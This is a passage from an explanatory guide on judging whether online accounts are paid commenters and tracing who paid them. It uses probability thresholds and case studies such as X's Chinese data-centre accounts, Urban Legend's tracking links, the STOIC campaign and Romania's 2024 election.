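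Genuine opponents far outnumber the 200 accounts. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 61% of 1,320 US adults opposed new data centres in their area, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. That corresponds to well over 100 million people, or more than 500,000 for each account. Opposition had been 49% in February and March, so the 12-point rise came after the January posts.

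Other polls differ on the exact level:

- Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that seven in ten Americans were opposed, including 48% of all Americans who were strongly opposed.
- Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gives the figure for November 2026.
- A Harvard/MIT poll cited in Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) found only 32% opposed and 40% in favour.

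Even the lowest of these figures means tens of millions of people, and they have reasons that do not depend on China. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that half of Americans think data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January.

Some people think X's number captures only part of the activity. *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026), from the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon, argues that if China is using X in this way, it is probably active on other platforms too. This view has some support. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who posed as Americans and posted about data centres under the same obscure hashtag. OpenAI believes they worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. X could also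 count only the accounts it had detected, and China has an obvious interest in slowing its rival's AI industry.

On the other reading, somebody in China tried to join an American argument and failed. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters, "The debate existed already." DiResta points out that X did not disclose how much engagement the 200 accounts received or what the other 199,800 were doing. X's owner, Elon Musk, also needs data centres for his AI business. Before X's announcement, Linvill had found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

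The evidence favours the second reading as an explanation of public opinion. Other accounts may have gone undetected, but they would have to have caused a shift of 12 points in a few months, and nobody has shown that they had an audience. Even Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, who accuses Beijing of magnifying anger over data centres, told the Free Beacon that the opposition was otherwise organic.

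Opposition to data centres is so common that it is almost worthless as evidence of who is behind an account. If only one in a thousand opponents had ever posted about data centres on X, that would still be more than 100,000 people, compared with 200 suspected accounts. Anyone who called a random one of these critics a Chinese bot would be wrong about 499 times in 500.

The suspicion has nevertheless had consequences. Members of Congress from both parties responded to X's announcement by speaking of "psyops" (psychological operations). *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate, and data centre developers were also alleging such influence. Several campaign groups had to deny taking Chinese money. David Higgins II, the publisher of the Southern Maryland Chronicle,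 had to deny any connection with the suspected accounts because they had shared one of his site's articles.

### How much evidence each action needs

If acting against an unpaid person does r times as much harm as leaving a paid commenter alone, acting makes sense only when the probability that the account is paid exceeds r ÷ (1 + r). This threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 80% if acting against an unpaid person is four times as harmful.

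The values of r in this table are judgements, and a moderator of a small hobby forum might reasonably choose others.

| Action | r | Probability needed | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | 1/19 | 5% | One signal that is uncommon in the comparison group |
| Ask a question | 1/4 | 20% | Two signals, even if they partly overlap |
| Remove a post as paid | 4 | 80% | Several largely independent signals, or close coordination that the comparison group does not show |
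| Name a person in public | 99 | 99% | Direct evidence of payment, such as a contract, a payment record or an admission |

Watching an account means saving its comments and checking again later. This does almost no harm to an innocent person, so the 14% probability from a single test is enough to justify it.

A question to the commenter should be private and neutral, such as "Do you have any connection with this company?" Asking this way gives an employee or a fan the chance to explain. Silence proves little, and a denial doesn't settle the matter, but a denial becomes important if a payment record turns up later.

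Two independent signals of the strength used above give a 72% probability that an account is paid, which is not enough to remove a post as paid. A moderator who acted on them would remove posts from 89 accounts, about 25 of them unpaid. Often the post breaks a rule against spam or repeated text, so the moderator can remove it for that reason without deciding whether the author was paid. The author should be able to appeal in either case.

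Naming someone as a paid commenter is almost impossible to undo, especially for a person like Irena, who posts under her own name in the town where she works. In theory, three independent signals would raise the probability that a suspicion is right to about 98%, but that figure depends on a guessed base rate, and the signals are hardly ever independent. No behavioural score should therefore be enough to name a person as paid.

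A journalist can still publish the pattern without the names, as Vijeh did with the knife forums. A report that 40 accounts posted the same sentence within a minute is accurate whether or not anybody paid for the posts.

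## Finding out who paid

An investigator who wants to name a client, and not just publish a pattern, has to establish four things:

1. These accounts act together (coordination).
2. This agency runs them, or pays the people who do (operation).
3. This client hired the agency (commission).
4. This money paid for the posts (payment).

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The Indian hashtag volunteers acted together, but no agency paid them a wage. An agency may run its own accounts to attract customers. A company may hire an agency for ordinary advertising and never learn that the agency's staff also post under invented names. A payment may also have had some other purpose, as may be true of some payments from the Polymarket executive's PayPal account.

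Uncertainty compounds with each step from the accounts to the payment. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that the accounts are coordinated, 90% sure of the agency if they are, 90% sure of the client if the agency is right, and 90% sure of the payment if the client is right. The probability that all four conclusions are correct is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. With 80% at each step, it falls to 41%. A single document, such as an invoice from the agency to the client that lists the posts, can establish nearly everything at once.

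### Who can obtain which evidence

| Evidence | Who can obtain it | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Anyone | Coordination | Volunteers also copy one another |
| Tracking links | Anyone, while the links still work | Coordination, operation | They seldom identify the client |
| Leaked or forwarded briefs | People who receive them, and reporters they trust | Operation, sometimes commission | The named client may be a front |
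| Undercover work | Reporters | Operation, payment to the reporter | The client's identity often rests on what organisers say |
| Platform logs | The platform or AI company | Coordination, operation | Outsiders cannot check them |
| Bank and campaign-finance records | Banks and authorities, or anyone if the law makes them public | Payment | The stated purpose may be vague or false |
| Court filings | Usually anyone, once a case is under way | Any of the four | They contain allegations until a court rules |
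| Admissions | Anyone who asks the right person | Any of the four | People may admit only part, or boast |

Outsiders can usually show that accounts are coordinated, and platforms can often identify the operator, but usually only people inside the arrangement can see who the client is and how the money moves. The undercover reporters in Moldova, for example, could prove that the network paid one of them, but they had only the organisers' word for who was funding it.

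A leak can expose several clients at once. Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* describes a break-in at Doublespeed, a startup that uses a phone farm to run at least hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts. The hacker could control more than 1,000 smartphones and see which products the accounts were promoting, often without the required disclosure. A list of promoted products doesn't establish who ordered the promotion, because a retailer or marketing contractor may have placed the order without the manufacturer's knowledge. Stolen files may also contain forgeries, so an investigator should check their names, dates and accounts against outside sources, as King and colleagues did with the Zhanggong emails.

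Investigators may look for a client who doesn't exist if they mistake real people expressing their own opinions for fake accounts. Cyabra, the company that contributed an analysis to StratCom's buying experiment, published a report about a supposed network of fake Norwegian-language accounts. When the Norwegian fact-checking site Faktisk.no looked into the report, several profiles that Cyabra had used as examples turned out to be authentic. Faktisk.no asked for the full list of accounts and an explanation of the method, but Cyabra's management did not respond.

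### The tracking links of Urban Legend

In November 2026, Model Republic reported that more than 80 influencers on X had likely taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. It inferred that they had worked through Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. The Midas Project, an AI safety advocacy group, publishes Model Republic, so the investigators were investigating some of their political opponents.

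Their main evidence was the route that a click takes:

1. A reader clicks on a shortened link in an influencer's post.
2. The link first opens an address at mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That address forwards the reader almost instantly to the promoted article.

Websites commonly track clicks, but here an intermediary tracked them instead of the destination site. Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. The AI posts belonged to at least two dozen campaigns, each promoting a different page.

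The evidence that the agency Urban Legend operated mycreator.studio is strong. Many of the final addresses contained a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and none named another source without also naming Urban Legend. If mycreator.studio were a tracking service open to any agency, some of the tags should have named other agencies alone. The magazine WIRED had also identified an older link address used by the agency in 2022. Links from that address had passed through mycreator.studio as early as 2021, and a creator who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used them.

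As evidence of payment, Model Republic relied on the terms of the agency, Urban Legend, which it found in an archived copy of the agency's web application from December 2023. The terms offer creators a fee for each "conversion", an action such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?... Sign up here" with a referral link to the agency.

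This makes it likely that the influencers posted under an arrangement that paid them. It does not show how much any of them earned, and someone whose followers never clicked may have earned nothing. The terms are also almost three years older than the latest campaigns. A person may also have copied a link from somebody else's post, which an investigator can test by checking whether each account consistently uses its own creator code.

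The evidence about clients varies much more:

- One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the group behind the paid lifestyle videos about China. This is good evidence for that campaign, though not for the others.
- Several campaigns promoted articles by the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, a group linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. The group may have paid, but so may anyone else who liked the articles.
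- Some campaigns promoted Nvidia's letter on open-weight AI, an interview with its then chief executive Jensen Huang, or sales of its chips to China. These posts helped Nvidia, which does not establish that Nvidia ordered them.

Some of the promoted articles may themselves have been advertisements. The site Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in these campaigns under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of editorial articles, published an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to the piece appeared within two and a half hours of publication. The short gap suggests that somebody planned the article and its promotion together, but it does not show who did.

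Urban Legend declined to comment, and the sites did not respond. An agency's refusal to comment is weak evidence because a firm with confidential contracts would probably refuse to discuss them whatever they covered.

The Midas Project's position on AI gives readers a reason to check its work. They can do so because Model Republic published the data, and a redirect leads to the same place whoever clicks on it. Model Republic also reported that three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, which makes it harder to explain the promotion as the work of industry money. An advocacy group's leanings matter more when it guesses who the clients are, because readers have less evidence to check.

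### The accounts that defended Nvidia

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published a few days earlier, concerns alias accounts. Dozens of accounts defended Huang, and six of them used almost identical wording to point out that he had said months earlier that China would not get Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Model Republic connected these accounts to a network of more than 400. Since November 2025 the network had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mostly against limits on chip exports. Dozens of the accounts had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former US national security official who supports such limits. One account posted the same reply to a member of Congress three times in eight minutes.

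The accounts posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil artist. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States but warned that the location might be inaccurate for nearly all of these, which suggests that they used a VPN or proxy, though many genuine users do too. The same network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. This is more revealing, because an Nvidia enthusiast has no obvious reason to promote that group, while an agency with two clients does.

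Model Republic traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business, and associates the campaign with the name Koios. An earlier investigation by the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, summarised in BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee*, linked a company of that name to fake profiles on X and websites that defended Serbia's president.

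Attributing the comments to a firm is more plausible if the firm has done similar work before. But when a firm closes, its employees, software and account passwords can go to a successor or to several competitors. A link between the accounts and an old operation is therefore stronger evidence of where the accounts came from than of who controls them today.

Nvidia said it had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to identify their source, so far without success. If that is true, a contractor, a lobbying group or an investor could have acted for the company's benefit without telling it. There is strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated, and it points to an operator, but it does not identify a client. Model Republic also has a more personal stake in this story than in most, because the accounts attacked the AI company Anthropic for its views on safety and dismissed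 calls to slow the industry down.

### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

In a case from 2024, investigators got further because outside researchers, technology companies and reporters each supplied a different part of the evidence.

Researchers first found the accounts through public posts. Some belonged to a supposed Canadian citizens' group that accused Muslim immigrants of trying to impose Islamic law. According to CyberScoop, the accounts often used nearly identical language, and many of the accounts, pages and websites were created around February. The group's Instagram page was older but had changed its username at least five times, a common sign that somebody has repurposed an account.

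Meta and OpenAI then traced much of the activity to STOIC, an Israeli political marketing firm. OpenAI could see that people in Israel were using its models to write material for the network, and it found that material on several social media platforms and on four websites that posed as activist groups. When platforms disabled the accounts, the operation acquired new ones. Michigan Public (2024) reported that National Public Radio reporters also found traces of STOIC in the source code of websites. That evidence matters because outsiders could inspect it, unlike the companies' logs.

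Neither the logs nor the source code could show who had hired the firm. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign with a budget of about $2 million, a figure that Marfa Public Radio (2024) repeated. According to JNS, a Jewish news agency, the Times based its report on four unnamed current and former members of the ministry and on documents about the campaign. Israel objected to the story, the responsible minister denied it, and STOIC did not answer National Public Radio's questions.

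The evidence that STOIC ran the accounts is strong, because two companies with separate logs reached the same conclusion. Readers have to trust the newspaper for the rest. The documents are better evidence than the number of sources, because four insiders could share a grievance, but outsiders can't examine the documents. The denial is weak evidence, because a ministry would deny paying whether or not it had.

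STOIC also appears to have been interested in the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. OpenAI's models refused its requests for personal information about people who had commented publicly on the federation. An agency may run several campaigns at once, so proof that it controls an account does not show which client paid for each post.

### A known agency and an unknown backer

A week before a Democratic congressional primary in Illinois in March 2026, an influencer in Florida with about 100,000 followers received an offer of $1,500 to publish one negative post about the candidate Kat Abughazaleh on Instagram and TikTok. The liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026) recounts this from an investigation by the news channel MS NOW.

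The founder of Advocators, a marketing agency that works with small-scale influencers, had forwarded the offer. In its brief, a group called Democracy Unmuted encouraged creators to "look past viral personalities" and ask who was running and why. A Missouri creator with about a million followers accepted, then deleted the post and apologised to Abughazaleh after the arrangement became public.

Reporters therefore knew the agency and the price, and had the brief and an admission from someone who had posted, but they still didn't know who was behind the client. The brief named Democracy Unmuted, which had registered its website about two weeks earlier. The site listed no contact details and didn't identify who ran the group.

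Some people assumed the money came from a large national organisation, such as the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC. Others suspected Abughazaleh's main opponent, Daniel Biss, whose campaign denied it. Both guesses were based on who might want her to lose, which in a crowded primary included every other candidate. On 15 March, two days before the vote, the backer was still unknown.

The agency is the best place to look in such a case because somebody has to pay its invoices. A reporter can ask Advocators who signed the contract and which account the money came from, and ask creators whose name was on their payments. Campaign-finance reports may help later, but they may name only an intermediary, and they arrive too late for people who have already voted.

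### Romania's misleading campaign

Payment records can also contradict the obvious theory about who paid. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate sympathetic to Russia, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of attention on TikTok. Part of the surge involved influencers hired through FameUp, a platform that matches advertisers with creators. They described the qualities of a good president without naming a candidate, and many comments under their videos named Georgescu.

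Intelligence documents declassified on 4 December compared this campaign to a Russian one in Ukraine. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

Later that month, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the payments to the National Liberal Party, a pro-European party with its own candidate. The party had hired the agency Kensington Communication, which placed the campaign through FameUp. Kensington said the campaign's slogan had changed without its agreement.

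The payment trail undermined the theory that Russia had bought these influencers' videos. It didn't show that the Liberals wanted to help Georgescu, or who wrote the comments promoting him. His supporters, a hired team or a foreign state could have taken advantage of vague videos that somebody else had paid for. The trail also didn't show whether Russia was behind other parts of his online support, such as the thousands of TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote. An investigator has to attribute each part of a campaign separately, even if all the parts helped the same person.

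### Why benefit is not proof

The Romanian party paid for a campaign that ended up helping a rival, so the client and the beneficiary were different. More often, a campaign benefits many people. If Irena's neighbours praise the planned shopping centre, the developer gains, but the builder, the owner of the land next door and the mayor who approved the plan may gain too.

As in the earlier odds calculation, evidence is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. The posts about chip exports would help Nvidia whether the company, an investor or a Chinese customer paid for them, so the benefit to Nvidia doesn't show which of them paid. It is a reason to list the company as a possible client and ask it for a response.

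Another example is a large network of pro-Trump bots that Cyabra discovered. Fortune (2023) reported that the bots attacked Trump's Republican rival Nikki Haley and insisted that Ron DeSantis could not beat Trump but would make a great running mate. Trump was the obvious beneficiary, but nobody knew who had created the accounts. The possibilities included his campaign, a rich supporter, a foreign government and an opponent hoping that the bots would embarrass him when discovered.

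Who benefits from a campaign is better evidence of who paid for it when combined with something only a few people could know or do. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examines PRISONBREAK, a network of X profiles that used AI-generated material to call for the overthrow of Iran's government. Many governments, exile groups and private citizens would welcome that outcome. The researchers gave weight to timing, because the network's activity seemed at least partly synchronised with Israel's military campaign against Iran in June 2025.

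Timing is strong evidence only if it is precise. A sympathiser can react to an air strike within minutes of the first news report, but can't publish prepared material about it before anyone outside the military knows of it. An investigator should compare the time of each post with the time of the earliest public report, as well as the time of the event itself.

A suspected sponsor's history of similar campaigns also makes it more likely, before other evidence is considered, that it paid for a new one. Michigan Public reports that an Israeli foreign ministry official told a newspaper in 2009 that the ministry was setting up a team to promote Israel online. This made the later accusation about STOIC more believable, but that accusation concerned a different ministry and came 15 years later.

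### Intermediaries and false trails

Every firm between the client and the poster adds a contract that the investigator has to find. The poster may not know who the client is, and the client may have asked for "outreach" without wanting to know how the agency would do it. Payments through several firms, like those from Tom Steyer's campaign to a commentator, can be legal and still make the source of the money hard to trace.

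Some intermediaries exist mainly on paper. Correctiv (2024), a German investigative newsroom, traced companies connected to Doppelganger, a Russian propaganda campaign, to a London building where well over 5,000 companies are registered. Anyone can rent a "virtual office" there for about £40 a year. One of the companies, TNSecurity Ltd, was registered on 29 August 2023. According to the internet research group Qurium, it hosted hundreds of web domains that the campaign used for links to its content.

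A British address in this case showed only where somebody had filed a form. A website's country code, an invoice from a letterbox company or the location shown on a profile also doesn't establish where the operators work. Registration dates, directors who appear at several companies and shared servers are stronger evidence of a connection, although thousands of unrelated firms may share a cheap office or hosting provider.

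Operators can also leave evidence that points to someone else. The security company Alethea describes a network that tried to shift the blame for Matryoshka, a Russian influence operation, onto Ukraine. One account posted a Microsoft-branded video claiming that Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had called Matryoshka a Ukrainian project. Higgins condemned the video. A reporter could have exposed this false evidence by asking him.

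A front organisation can mislead people for longer. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* describes a campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. The think tank published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably and gave lower scores to the United States, Germany, France and the European Union. Supporters of the Kremlin could then cite a study by an apparently independent body with international experts.

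Fortune (2026) reported that posts from the campaign's individual accounts got few views, while its Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. Someone who followed the citations would have reached an institute in Israel and might have stopped there. OpenAI could see the ChatGPT accounts behind the material, but an outside reader could not.

Investigators can better allow for a false trail by asking how hard each clue would be to plant than by dismissing evidence that contradicts a favourite theory. Anyone can write a comment in clumsy English or use a flag as a profile picture, but it is much harder to fake years of bank transfers or logs held by two separate companies.

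### How to word the finding

A finding should claim only the steps that the evidence establishes. Suppose a local reporter is investigating the comments about Irena's shopping centre. The wording could become stronger as evidence arrives:

| What the reporter has | What the reporter can write |
|---|---|
| Posts that repeat the same four arguments | "Ten accounts posted the same four arguments within a week." |
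| A tracking code from one agency in all ten accounts' links | "The accounts probably worked with this agency. We do not know whether it paid them." |
| A brief that a resident received and forwarded | "The agency offered residents money to support the centre. We do not know its client." |
| A contract between the developer and the agency for unspecified publicity | "The developer hired the agency. The contract does not mention comments." |
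| An invoice for the comments and a matching bank transfer | "The developer paid the agency for the comments." |

Words for probability need a consistent meaning. US intelligence agencies use "likely" for 55 to 80%, "very likely" for 80 to 95% and "almost certain" for 95 to 99%. If a conclusion depends on four steps that are each very likely, at 90%, the conclusion itself is only likely. A writer should therefore apply these words to a particular claim, such as the identity of the agency, rather than to the whole investigation.

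Published investigations offer models at each level. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) describes more than 50 accounts as showing "signs of inauthenticity and possible coordination", wording that makes no claim about a client. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) says only that its evidence may link two networks.

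Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* states that a network of propaganda websites is "very likely operated by" a man it names, with support from a Moscow research centre and Russian military intelligence.

Fittarelli and colleagues wrote that they had systematically reviewed alternative explanations before choosing the one most consistent with the evidence, an unidentified Israeli government agency or a subcontractor under its close supervision. They named both possibilities because the evidence did not show which was correct. Listing the rejected explanations lets readers judge whether the investigators missed one.

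Platforms should meet the same standard. When X announced in August 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm, TweakTown attributed the claim to X in its headline, *X says it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026). Reports should attribute a conclusion this way when nobody else can inspect the logs behind it.

Qualifications can disappear when others repeat a story. Model Republic wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) states the payment as fact in its headline, although its summary says "allegedly". *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) does the same, although its summary says "reportedly".

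Udinmwen's summary also narrowed the subject. Model Republic counted more than 80 influencers across some two dozen AI campaigns, only some of which concerned chip sales, but Udinmwen describes all the influencers as praising exports to China. It is safer to rely on the original investigation than on such a story, and three articles based on that investigation are not three independent sources.

Before publication, reporters should give everyone named a chance to answer specific questions. If a contractor ran the accounts, a company can answer no to "Are you behind these accounts?" It is better to ask whether the company, or anyone acting for it, paid a named agency during specific months, what the contract covered and who approved the posts. The story should include any precise denial next to the evidence, and payment records found later can show whether the denial was true.
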